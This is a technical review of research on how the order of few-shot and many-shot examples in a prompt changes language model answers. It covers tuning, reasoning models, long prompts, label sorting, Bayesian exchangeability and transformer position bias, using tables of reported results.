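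Extra training by Xiang and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat less sensitive to order on film reviews with five possible ratings. Among questions that the majority vote got right, the share that at least one of 20 orders got wrong fell from 56.6% to 15.9%. Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly, from 50.1% to 51.8%. So a model that reads from left to right need not be highly sensitive to order. Some sensitivity remained, though, and it grew when the prompt had more than the ten examples used in training. With 50 examples the share was 38.5%, compared with 64.3% without the extra training. Xiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, so their result is weaker evidence about new tasks than that of Chen and colleagues.

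### Ordinary instruction tuning and RLHF

*Let's Learn Step by Step* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a matched comparison. It tested base and chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Mixtral-8x7B, comparing a random order of four or five examples with an order from easy to hard. The tasks came from scientific papers, such as identifying why an author cites another work. In the base models, the easy-to-hard order lowered F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 7.16% on average. The tuned versions improved with that order, and where a base model also improved, its tuned version improved more.

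Liu and colleagues conclude that base models lack sensitivity to an easy-to-hard order and that models learn to benefit from it during instruction tuning. Their results fit the second conclusion, but a model that loses 7% when its examples move is sensitive to order, even if it doesn't gain from this one. Because the experiment tests only one designed order, it can't measure order spread or show whether base or instruction-tuned models vary more across random shuffles.

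Instruction-tuned models can still have large order effects. On a task about how two sentences from a paper relate, the instruction-tuned Mixtral scored 42.4% with four examples in random order and 52.2% with the examples ordered from easy to hard.

Pecher and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a chat model that its developers made by further training Mistral. This looks like the missing matched pair, but the name Mistral-7B covers both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, and the comparison isn't a clean one in any case. Their measure is a ratio:

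importance of order = (deviation due to order − deviation due to the other choices) / overall deviation

The other choices include which examples go into the prompt and how the data is split into training and test sets. A score above zero means that order affects the results more than all of these choices combined. On film reviews with two labels, the score was −0.16 for Mistral and −0.44 for Zephyr. Order generally mattered more on tasks with more than two labels, except for Zephyr, though Zephyr scored 0.29 on one such task.

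These scores may mean that further training made Mistral less sensitive to example order, but the score is a ratio, so it can also fall because the effect of the other choices grew. For Zephyr on film reviews, the deviation due to order was 0.46 points and the overall deviation was 1.04, so a score of −0.44 implies about 0.91 points from the other choices. If those choices had caused less variation, the score would have been higher with the same 0.46 points from order.

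There is even less evidence on RLHF. Xiang and colleagues compared Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Vicuna, a Llama model that other researchers tuned on conversations shared by users. They gave both models the same prompts and always took the most likely next word. Of the questions each model answered correctly under most example orders, the table gives the share it got wrong under at least one.

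| Task | Llama-2-chat 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2-chat 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five ratings | 56.6% | 46.9% | 60.5% | 52.4% |
| Film reviews, two labels | 8.1% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Duplicate questions | 74.9% | 68.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Next number in a sequence | 37.9% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Rounding numbers | 35.3% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| MMLU | 23.7% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

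Vicuna was less sensitive to example order than Llama-2-chat on all three classification tasks at both sizes, while Llama-2-chat was less sensitive on number sequences. On the other tasks, the differences were small and favored neither model consistently. RLHF clearly didn't give Llama-2-chat a general advantage, but the two models also differ in the rest of their tuning. Xiang and colleagues don't specify which version of Vicuna they used, so the two may not share a base model.

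The same experiments show that the label "instruction-tuned" predicts little about order sensitivity. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-UL2 had a share of 10.1% on the five-rating film reviews, while Llama-2-chat 13B had 58.4% in the same run. Flan-UL2 was also more accurate. The results from Li and colleagues don't suggest a large benefit from tuning either. Their Llama models were instruction-tuned and their Qwen models were base models, yet at 3 billion parameters the Llama model had the larger spread.

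### Twenty examples of toxic language

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, tested only tuned models. The six models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had all been through preference training, the group of methods that includes RLHF. The study ran them on five sets of social media posts that people had labelled for sexism, hate speech or offensive language. Each prompt held ten toxic and ten harmless examples, either shuffled or with all the harmless ones first. Random shuffles of twenty examples almost never produce that sorted order.

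They also chose the examples in three ways (at random, or by how much the human labellers had disagreed), which gives 15 comparisons between a sorted and a shuffled prompt for each model. The table summarises these comparisons in points of macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Model | Average change from shuffling | Comparisons where shuffled was better | Average size of the gap |
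|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +2.7 | 13 of 15 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +2.1 | 12 of 15 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | −3.8 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −0.8 | 4 of 15 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | +0.3 | 7 of 15 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | +1.0 | 7 of 15 | 3.1 |

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco conclude that the better order depends on model size. The smallest models did better on shuffled examples in 25 of 30 comparisons, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did better on sorted examples, also in 25 of 30. They report opposite preferences for the two largest models, but the counts for both are close to even.

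The average gap doesn't shrink steadily with size. It is smallest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the 72-billion Qwen has the same gap as the 3-billion Llama. Much of the 72-billion Qwen's gap comes from one comparison, on tweets about Brexit, where the score was 48.8 with sorted examples and 69.2 with shuffled ones. That test set has 168 tweets, only 18 of them hateful, so a few changed answers can change the score a lot. One score for the 7-billion Qwen is identical to the 3-billion model's score on the same test and may be a copying error. Without it, the average change for the 7-billion model would be closer to −2.

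The gaps may also include failures to answer in the required format, which Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco scored as "harmless". They used only one shuffle per prompt, so part of each gap depends on which shuffle they happened to get. The results still show that the scores of tuned models, including large ones, can change by several points when the examples are sorted by label. Without results for the matching base models, we can't tell whether tuning made the models more or less sensitive to order.

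### Models trained to reason

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues tested two small distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger model, R1. The distilled models' average order spread was 0.0362 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.0287 at 7 billion, compared with 0.0134 and 0.0119 for Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. They had a larger spread than the Qwen2.5 models on every task.

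| Task | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Distilled, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Distilled, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.0091 | 0.0589 | 0.0119 | 0.0459 |
| DBPedia | 0.0234 | 0.0441 | 0.0119 | 0.0337 |
| Article topics | 0.0121 | 0.0437 | 0.0160 | 0.0232 |
| Article locations | 0.0087 | 0.0391 | 0.0089 | 0.0262 |
| MMLU | 0.0105 | 0.0191 | 0.0068 | 0.0131 |
| GSM8K | 0.0115 | 0.0184 | 0.0119 | 0.0149 |
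| MATH | 0.0123 | 0.0301 | 0.0159 | 0.0438 |

These pairs aren't matched, so they don't show that training a model to reason makes it two to three times as sensitive to order. DeepSeek built its distilled models on Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics version of Qwen, but Li and colleagues compared them with the general base models. The distilled models were much worse at some of the classification tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model sorted articles by topic correctly 22.4% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the general one. It did better on school arithmetic, scoring 59.2% against 36.2%.

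Long reasoning also adds noise, because a small difference early in a chain of several hundred words can lead to a different answer. Li and colleagues don't report their decoding settings, and without repeated runs of the same order, the size of this noise is unknown. By the earlier formula, though, independent flips can't produce a spread above about 0.0224 on 500 questions. The distilled models were above that limit on five of the seven tasks at each size, so many answers must have been changing together. On GSM8K and MMLU, noise could account for the whole spread.

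One possible explanation is that some orders lead a model to reason past a length limit, or to state its result in a way that the scoring program can't read, so that many questions fail at once. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 68.3% on GSM8K in one of Li and colleagues' experiments and 16.6% in another, while the Qwen model of the same size averaged 59% in both. On MATH the distilled model scored 8.8% and the Qwen model 21.1%, which is strange for a model trained to reason about mathematics. Such failures would still matter to anyone using the model, but they wouldn't be evidence that order changes the reasoning itself.

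Running Qwen2.5-Math on the same prompts, with a generous length limit and repeated runs of each order, would distinguish between these explanations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that example order still affects newer reasoning models in the Qwen3 family when the prompt contains many worked solutions.

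## From ten examples to a thousand in labelling tasks

The two main studies of 2021 both concluded that adding examples doesn't eliminate order sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the variance persists with more data, but they tested prompts with no more than 16 examples. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using GPT-2 models, trying at most 24 orders of each set. These prompts were very short by current standards. In labelling tasks with one-line inputs, an example takes about 25 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so 16 examples fill about 400 tokens. A model that accepts 32,000 tokens has room for roughly a thousand examples.

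### Adding examples one at a time

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, varied the number and order of examples together. They drew 20 examples at random, put them in a random order and measured accuracy with only the first example in the prompt, then the first two, and so on up to all 20. They repeated this for 20 random orders of the same examples, then repeated the whole procedure with four more sets of examples. They ran the experiment on eight models with 0.16 to 13 billion parameters and on eight tasks, including film reviews and paraphrase detection.

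Averaged over the orders, accuracy rose mostly over the first eight examples and then levelled off, as earlier studies had suggested. But for single orders, accuracy kept jumping up and down all the way to 20 examples, and the best result for a given set could come with any number of examples. The average is therefore a misleading guide to what a user will see, because a user writes one prompt in one order.

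Some of the jumping comes from the choice of examples rather than their order. Two orders differ only in the choice of example when the prompt contains one, only in arrangement when it contains all 20, and in both at lengths in between. Each step also puts a new example last, where recency bias gives it the most influence, so a model with a strong recency bias would produce jumpy curves even if the earlier examples had a steady effect.

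Schoch and Ji then tried to find examples that work well in any order. They ran Llama-2 13B on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, and scored each example by the average accuracy associated with it across orders. Results varied little between orders with either the six highest-scoring or the six lowest-scoring examples. They varied much more with randomly chosen examples, but accuracy was also higher once the prompt held more than one. With the six lowest-scoring examples, accuracy stayed at about the level the model reached with no examples, so their order probably mattered little because they had little influence on the answers.

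Going from ten examples to 50 doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to order either. In the film-review experiments by Xiang and colleagues, the ordinary Llama-2-chat 7B was somewhat more sensitive with 50 examples than with ten.

### Random reshuffles of 1,000 examples

Bertsch and colleagues tested much longer prompts, with as many as 2,000 examples. They mainly used five models with 7 billion parameters. Three were versions of Llama 2 that accept prompts of up to 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the others were Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each model on 250 questions per task. The table shows results on the five labelling tasks for the Llama 2 version that accepts 80,000 tokens.

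| Dataset | What the model sorts | Labels | Best accuracy | Examples needed to reach 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Questions, by kind of answer | 6 | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | The same questions, in finer categories | 50 | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU | Requests to an assistant | 68 | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | Queries from bank customers | 77 | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | Requests from several fields | 151 | 89.3% | 1,000 |

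They also ensured that the model always answered with a valid label. At each step, they added a large constant to the score of every token that could lead to one. This rules out the unreadable answers that may have inflated some of the order spreads discussed earlier.

On all five of Bertsch and colleagues' tasks, reshuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as reshuffling ten. They plotted the shares of changed answers on an axis marked from 5% to 25%, but didn't list the values or name the model. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* later reproduced the low sensitivity on labelling tasks with a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, measuring the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders. On reasoning tasks, this standard deviation rose as the prompt grew.

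Order still mattered at 1,000 examples. Suppose reshuffling the examples changes 10% of answers, and each change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. If the changes are independent, the earlier formula gives an order spread of about 1.4 points on a 250-question test, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two prompts whose true accuracies differ by one point.

Bertsch and colleagues don't report repeated runs with the examples in the same order, so part of each flip rate may be noise. This probably doesn't threaten the main finding. If rerunning an identical prompt changed 2% of answers at both prompt lengths, a fall from 20% to 9% would be a fall from about 18% to 7% without the noise, which is proportionally larger. Noise could exaggerate the decline only if it shrank faster than the order effect as prompts grew.

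### Whether rising accuracy explains the fall

A more serious difficulty is that accuracy also rose over the same range. The Llama 2 version with the longest context window gained an average of 36.8 points between ten and 1,000 examples. Its best scores average 86%, so it must have answered slightly under half of the questions correctly with ten examples. This is unsurprising, since ten examples can show at most ten of the 151 labels in Clinic-150.

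As accuracy rose, the ceiling on correctness flips described earlier fell from about 50% to about 25%. If the flip rate stayed at a fixed fraction of its ceiling, it would halve between ten and 1,000 examples without any change in how the model responds to order. Flips from one wrong label to another became even more limited, because the share of wrong answers fell from over 50% to about 15%.

The earlier calculation supports the same conclusion, because a better model changed fewer answers under an equally strong recency bias. Rising accuracy could therefore produce most or all of the fall that Bertsch and colleagues found.

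A fairer test would compare prompt lengths between which accuracy hardly changes, such as 75 and 1,000 examples on TREC. The Llama 2 version in the table reached 95% of its best TREC score with 75 examples, so its accuracy could rise by only about 4.5 points after that. The ceiling on correctness flips would fall from about 25% to 18%, or by a little over a quarter. If the flip rate fell by much more than that, accuracy alone would be an unlikely explanation, which comparing only ten examples with 1,000 can't show.

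The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. Bertsch and colleagues left out tasks on which more examples don't help, including TacRED, which asks for the relation between two people or things named in a sentence. In *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models between one and five examples for each of TacRED's 41 labels. As the prompt grew, the score of the base model Mistral-7B fell from 53.3 to 42.3, while GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger commercial model, improved from 74.4 to 84.2. If higher accuracy makes answers less sensitive to order, adding examples should make GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive on this task and may make Mistral more sensitive. Neither study tested this by reshuffling the examples.

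Someone labelling customer messages gets steadier answers whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting what will happen on a new task. If the answers become steadier because they become more accurate, a long prompt will reduce order sensitivity only where the added examples improve accuracy.

### Sorting the examples by label

Bertsch and colleagues also tested grouping the examples by label. This had very little effect with few examples. With 1,169 examples from Clinic-150, the most that fit into the 32,000-token version of Llama 2, grouping lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. The model averaged 84.4% with the same number of examples in random order.

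A drop of 25.7 points means that at least 25.7% of answers changed. Judging by the plot, random reshuffles of 1,000 examples changed perhaps 12% at most. So at about the same prompt length, sorting the examples changed at least twice as many answers as shuffling them. The drop from sorting also grew with the number of examples, while the effect of a random shuffle shrank.

Sorting a short prompt by label changes little because few of its examples share a label. If the 151 labels were equally common, about 74% of random ten-example prompts would contain no label twice, so any order would already be grouped by label. With 1,169 examples, each label appears about eight times, and about 1,018 of the 1,168 pairs of neighbouring examples share a label after sorting, compared with about seven in a random order.

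Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco, who sorted 20 examples into two label groups, found much smaller and less consistent effects. Their models were instruction-tuned, while Llama 2 32k is a base model, so the studies differ in more than prompt length. The large penalty comes from one model on one task and may be smaller in other models.

### Why a sorted prompt might hurt

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model needs to process examples with different labels close to one another. When a left-to-right model processes an example, it draws on earlier ones through attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes. An example labelled "card not working" might be more informative right after one labelled "lost or stolen card", because the contrast shows where one category ends and the other begins. In a sorted prompt, most nearby examples have the same label, and the model seems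 unable to compensate by drawing on examples further away.

A related experiment divided the prompt into blocks and restricted which earlier examples each example could draw on, but the final question could still draw on all the examples. The results below are for 500 Banking-77 examples in blocks of 50, using the 80,000-token version of Llama 2.

| What each example can draw on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
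| All earlier examples (normal processing) | 80.04% |
| Its own block only | 18.72% |
| Its own block and the one before | 51.16% |
| Its own block and the first block of the prompt | 62.15% |
| Its own block, the one before and the first | 75.12% |
| Its own block, the two before and the first | 77.51% |

The first block helps because it acts as an "attention sink". These models attend to the start of the text by default, so cutting it off disrupts their processing. With that block and two neighbouring ones available, accuracy came within three points of normal. In a similar test with the 32,000-token version, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of normal accuracy, but blocks of fewer than ten gave accuracy near zero. Models in these tests therefore needed some context for each example but very little from far away. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of a long prompt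 comes from the model finding relevant examples when it processes the final question.

The 2024 version of the paper also reports results for sorted prompts with limited attention. Sorting still lowered accuracy, but no more than it did with normal attention. This supports the idea that models gain little from distant examples under normal attention, since removing access to them didn't make results on sorted prompts any worse.

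Still, a sorted prompt contains some contrasts between labels. In Clinic-150, 50 consecutive sorted examples cover six or seven labels, compared with about 43 in a random order. If mixing is what matters, then six or seven labels are too few, or contrasts help only between examples much less than 50 apart.

Recency bias could also explain the penalty. The last 50 examples of a sorted prompt contain only a handful of the 151 labels, so a model that favours recent labels will tend to choose from that handful even when the right answer is elsewhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested models on six tasks with between 28 and 174 labels, using prompts of up to 50,000 tokens, and found that the models tended to favour labels near the end. How the examples were spread through the prompt also strongly affected the scores of some models, including GPT-4 Turbo.

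Accuracy figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a count of the wrong labels would. Under recency bias, the wrong answers on a sorted prompt should cluster on the labels at the end, and putting other labels last should shift the errors to those labels. If the examples are simply less informative when they aren't next to examples with other labels, errors should go mainly to labels with similar meanings, wherever those labels appear in the prompt.

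### How often a random shuffle produces a sorted prompt

Random shuffles of long prompts almost never produce a sorted one, as noted earlier, and the chance falls quickly as examples are added. For n examples, half of each of two labels, the number of label patterns is

n! / ((n/2)!)²

and two of these equally likely patterns are fully sorted. The table gives the chance that a random order is fully sorted, and the chance that an experimenter who tries 24 random orders will hit at least one that is.

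| Examples | Label patterns | Chance that one random order is sorted | Chance that 24 random orders include a sorted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 33% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 70 | 2.9% | 50% |
| 12 | 924 | 0.22% | 5% |
| 16 | 12,870 | 0.016% | 0.4% |

Testing 24 orders of four examples covers sorted prompts, which group the examples by label, well. Testing 24 orders of 16 examples would almost never include a sorted prompt, so the worst order found will probably be milder. The measured gap between the best and worst orders could shrink for that reason alone. The same applies to the flip rates from Bertsch and colleagues, whose reshuffles of 1,000 examples from 151 labels would almost never have grouped the examples by label.

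A long prompt can easily end up sorted by accident, though. A spreadsheet of past customer queries may list them by category, and pasting its rows into a prompt unchanged would produce the same harmful order. Shuffling the rows first is an easy way to avoid this.

### Ordering by similarity or difficulty

Designed orders don't always harm performance. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a random order with two orders based on how closely each example resembled the question, one with the most similar examples first and the other with them last, next to the question. The tasks covered translation, summarising and reasoning as well as labelling. The table gives average scores and their standard deviations.

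| Order | Summarising | Translation | Reasoning | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.310 ± 0.004 | 0.553 ± 0.004 | 0.650 ± 0.023 | 0.539 ± 0.007 |
| Most similar first | 0.307 ± 0.006 | 0.557 ± 0.004 | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.534 ± 0.010 |
| Most similar last | 0.309 ± 0.003 | 0.552 ± 0.007 | 0.648 ± 0.021 | 0.539 ± 0.005 |

All the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Baek and colleagues don't name the model or the number of examples for this test, but the scores for the random order match those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro elsewhere in the paper. Putting the most relevant examples last didn't help with labelling. It should have helped if the model had followed the most recent examples closely, because similar inputs often share a label.

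Bertsch and colleagues found the same with smaller models. For each question, they picked examples based on shared words and listed them by relevance. Shuffling the list three times made no significant difference to performance on any of their tasks.

Ordering examples from easy to hard also seems to lose its value in longer prompts. Liu and colleagues had improved instruction-tuned models with one such method, using four or five examples. When Baek and colleagues tested that method with many examples, labelling accuracy was 0.543, compared with 0.539 for random examples. In a separate test with 64 examples, they ordered them by a language model's difficulty ratings. This gave a significant gain in three of 54 comparisons across three models and 18 datasets, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

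Baek and colleagues conclude that order doesn't affect the performance of models that accept long prompts. Their evidence is narrower, because they compared average scores, which can stay the same while many individual answers change, and didn't group the examples by label. The results do show that a user with hundreds of examples gains little from arranging them by similarity or difficulty. Tailoring the order to each question also takes more computation, because the system has to process the whole prompt every time instead of processing the examples once and reusing the result.

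A bad order also affects every question that uses the same prompt. If someone processes a sorted list of 1,169 examples once and uses it for 10,000 customer queries, the penalty applies to all of them, and repeating a query won't reveal it.

### Recency bias inside the model

Training a model on long prompts might weaken its recency bias, since favouring the last label does more harm when there are many examples to learn from. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this by switching off 24 components it had identified as "brakes" on recency. The model then favoured whichever label came last. With the components working, reordering twelve examples did not change the mean margin, which measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another.

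They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 400 more steps. One copy trained on prompts with many examples and the other on prompts with few, with everything else the same. They had predicted that the prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes. Switching the brakes off raised the margin by 1.32 in the copy trained on many examples and by 1.44 in the other, with uncertainty ranges that mostly overlap (0.81 to 1.82 and 0.86 to 2.01). Training on many examples therefore did not measurably strengthen the brakes, although 400 steps is a small amount and longer training could still have an effect.

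The mean margin did not change, but it is averaged over orders and questions, so moving the examples could still make some answers more certain and others less certain. It was also measured on shuffled examples, and grouped examples can give quite different results even when the grouping has nothing to do with labels. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), the prompts mixed examples of two simple tasks with examples that combined both. Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B scored very differently depending on whether the combined examples came first, in the middle, last or shuffled among the others, so the researchers shuffled the examples in their other experiments.

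## Why shuffles can matter less while order still matters

In the labelling experiments, shuffling a long prompt changed fewer answers than shuffling a short one, while sorting it by label did more damage. A model can show both effects if its answers draw on more examples as the prompt grows but some positions still have more influence than others. The natural baseline is a learner whose answers don't depend on order.

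### A learner that ignores order

Suppose the examples are independent draws from one task, like repeated tosses of the same coin. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible version θ of the task. It then multiplies this by the probability of each example under that version:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ)

A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so the learner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the examples come in. For instance, a learner that first treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and then sees three heads and one tail, puts the chance of another head at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds, no matter when the tail came up.

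Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, any predictor that treats its data as exchangeable behaves like a Bayesian learner with some prior. If a language model's predictions depend on the order of independent examples, it isn't doing exact Bayesian inference on them, whatever its prior.

A good learner should ignore the order of examples only when the order contains no information. If the task changes halfway through the prompt, the learner should give the later examples more weight.

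### Do language models behave this way?

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. Under this property, a model's prediction for the next observation after n observations should equal its prediction for one several steps later, averaged over everything that might come in between. If the two predictions differed, swapping the observations would change their probabilities.

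In one experiment, models saw 50 simulated tosses of a biased coin and continued the sequence many times, for either 25 or 100 more tosses. The test was whether these continuations drifted further than those of a Bayesian reference model. Over 25 tosses, Llama 2, Mistral and the GPT-3 models mostly stayed within the expected range, while GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, failures were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations.

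Models fail on long continuations partly because each step adds another chance of error. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues also didn't shuffle any examples. A model that fails their test can't be fully exchangeable, but the test doesn't measure how many answers a shuffle would change.

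Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exchangeable but argue that the more useful question is how much this costs. They measure the cost in log loss, which penalises a prediction by how little probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose one order gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. The two predictions lose 0.15 and 1.00 bits, or 0.58 on average. If someone averages the two predictions first, the result is 70%, which loses only 0.51 bits. Chlon and colleagues prove that this holds generally:

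average excess loss of one order = excess loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using a single order

Excess loss here means loss beyond that of the Bayesian ideal, and the last term is never negative. After 256 random zeros and ones, the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were 0.020 bits from the ideal in a single order and 0.002 bits after averaging over orders. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.011 and 0.001. Order therefore seems to account for about nine tenths of the small remaining error. The comparison is rough because the single-order and averaged figures come from separate tests that measure the distance in opposite directions.

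Example order also had little effect on log loss on MMLU. With eight examples in 16 random orders, the 7-billion-parameter model's probability for the correct answer had a typical standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over the orders lowered its log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 (in natural-log units). A small change in probability can still flip an answer when two options are almost tied, so answers may flip often even when order has little effect on log loss.

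### What makes order matter in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. Attention on its own treats its input as an unordered set. Most language models make order matter by adding a mask, which stops each token from using information from later ones, and position encodings, which mark each token's position.

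Xiang and colleagues attribute the greater order sensitivity of left-to-right models to the mask, under which reordering the examples changes the context in which the model processes each one. The gap between the two kinds of model was wider on five-rating film reviews than on the MMLU questions described earlier. Of the reviews that left-to-right models usually rated correctly, they got 45–58% wrong in at least one order, compared with 7–19% for models whose prompt tokens can all draw on each other.

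The model with the lowest share, Flan-T5-XXL, also had the lowest accuracy (36.4%), so it may have been steady partly because it made little use of the examples. The two groups of models also differ in training.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*. They changed the mask, the position encodings or both in a single model, the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, then briefly trained each version on a collection of text tasks with eight examples per prompt. The table shows the results on one group of test tasks.

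| Design | Score | Answers that change when the examples are reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.4 | 25% |
| Positions that treat all examples alike | 38.4 | 30% |
| Mask that treats all examples alike | 44.8 | 10% |
| Both | 45.1 | 0% |

Changing the mask removed more than half of the flips, while changing only the positions removed none. Eliminating the effect of order required both changes. Four other designs that ignore order scored lower on average than the standard model, so removing order sensitivity can reduce accuracy if the design also limits what the model can learn from the examples. Fang and colleagues' full design avoided this loss, with an average score of 42.4 against 41.9 for the standard model, and 48.4 against 43.6 on tasks from unfamiliar domains.

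Chlon and colleagues instead found that positions mattered most. Without retraining Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position count at the beginning of each example. On a prediction task with 16 unordered examples, this cut the variance across orders by a factor of about 21, even though the left-to-right mask was still in place. Predictions became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the log loss from 0.124 to 0.660, because the model needed to know which example came first.

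The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A single symbol means much the same whatever comes before it, so the mask causes little distortion. A model can process a film review, or a question with its answer, quite differently depending on the examples before it. The experiments also differ in model size and in what they measure, and only Fang and colleagues retrained their model after each change.

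Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without position encodings, reordering the tosses had no effect beyond rounding error, and they concluded that encodings, not the architecture, break exchangeability. But they designed these models to ignore order when there are no encodings, so the experiment doesn't test whether a left-to-right mask also makes order matter. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) points to earlier work in which the mask let left-to-right models learn positions without any encodings.

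Removing order from a model's design can help when order is irrelevant. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) compared a standard GPT-2 design with one built to be exchangeable, training both on very short sequences. The exchangeable model, with 0.2 million parameters, worked well on longer sequences, while the standard model did poorly with 9 million.

### Which positions have the most influence

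Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, show mathematically that the mask favours early tokens, and that the effect grows with the number of layers. For example, suppose there are three tokens, and each layer replaces every token with an equal average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token contains a third of each. After two layers, it contains 61% of the first token, 28% of the second and 11% of the third, because the second token already contained half of the first. Common position encodings partly counteract this by favouring nearby tokens.

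With enough layers, this calculation would leave only the first token with any influence, which doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections, which carry each token's previous state forward into the next layer. If each layer in the three-token example keeps half of the old state and mixes in half of the new average, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least influence.

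Herasimchyk and colleagues used their theory to calculate how much each token influenced the output, then compared the results with measurements across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance from the measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the calculation without residual connections. The first and last tokens often had more influence than those in the middle.

### A vote with unequal weights

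A toy model shows how unequal influence can produce the pattern seen in the labelling experiments. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real model. Suppose a prompt has n examples, half labelled +1 and half −1, and the model's answer is a weighted vote:

V = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is the label of the i-th example from the end, and the weights add up to 1. Let the weights be proportional to 1/i, so the last example has twice the weight of the second-to-last and three times the weight of the third-to-last.

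In a random shuffle, each label has variance 1. Any two labels have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), because if one is +1, slightly more of the remaining labels are −1. The variance of the vote over shuffles is therefore

Var(V) = n/(n − 1) × (Σ wᵢ² − 1/n)

A learner that ignores order gives every example the same weight, so Σ wᵢ² equals 1/n and the variance is zero. Shuffling matters more as the weight becomes concentrated on fewer examples.

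For comparison, the table also includes weights that are multiplied by 0.8 at each step back from the end. The shuffle spread is the standard deviation of V over random shuffles, and the sorting shift is V when all the +1 examples come last.

| Examples | Shuffle spread, 1/i weights | Sorting shift, 1/i weights | Shuffle spread, factor 0.8 | Sorting shift, factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
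| 100 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

With 1/i weights, the effect of a shuffle nearly halves between 10 and 1,000 examples, while the effect of sorting grows by almost half. The model uses the same weighting rule at every length and remains sensitive to order.

The two rules differ in their effective number of examples, which can be measured as 1/Σ wᵢ². This is the number of equally weighted examples that would concentrate the vote to the same degree. With 1/i weights, it rises from 5.5 at 10 examples to 34 at 1,000. With the factor of 0.8, it never exceeds 9, because examples further back add almost nothing. The shuffle spread under the 0.8 rule then rises towards one third, since the few labels at the end of a long prompt can be very unbalanced.

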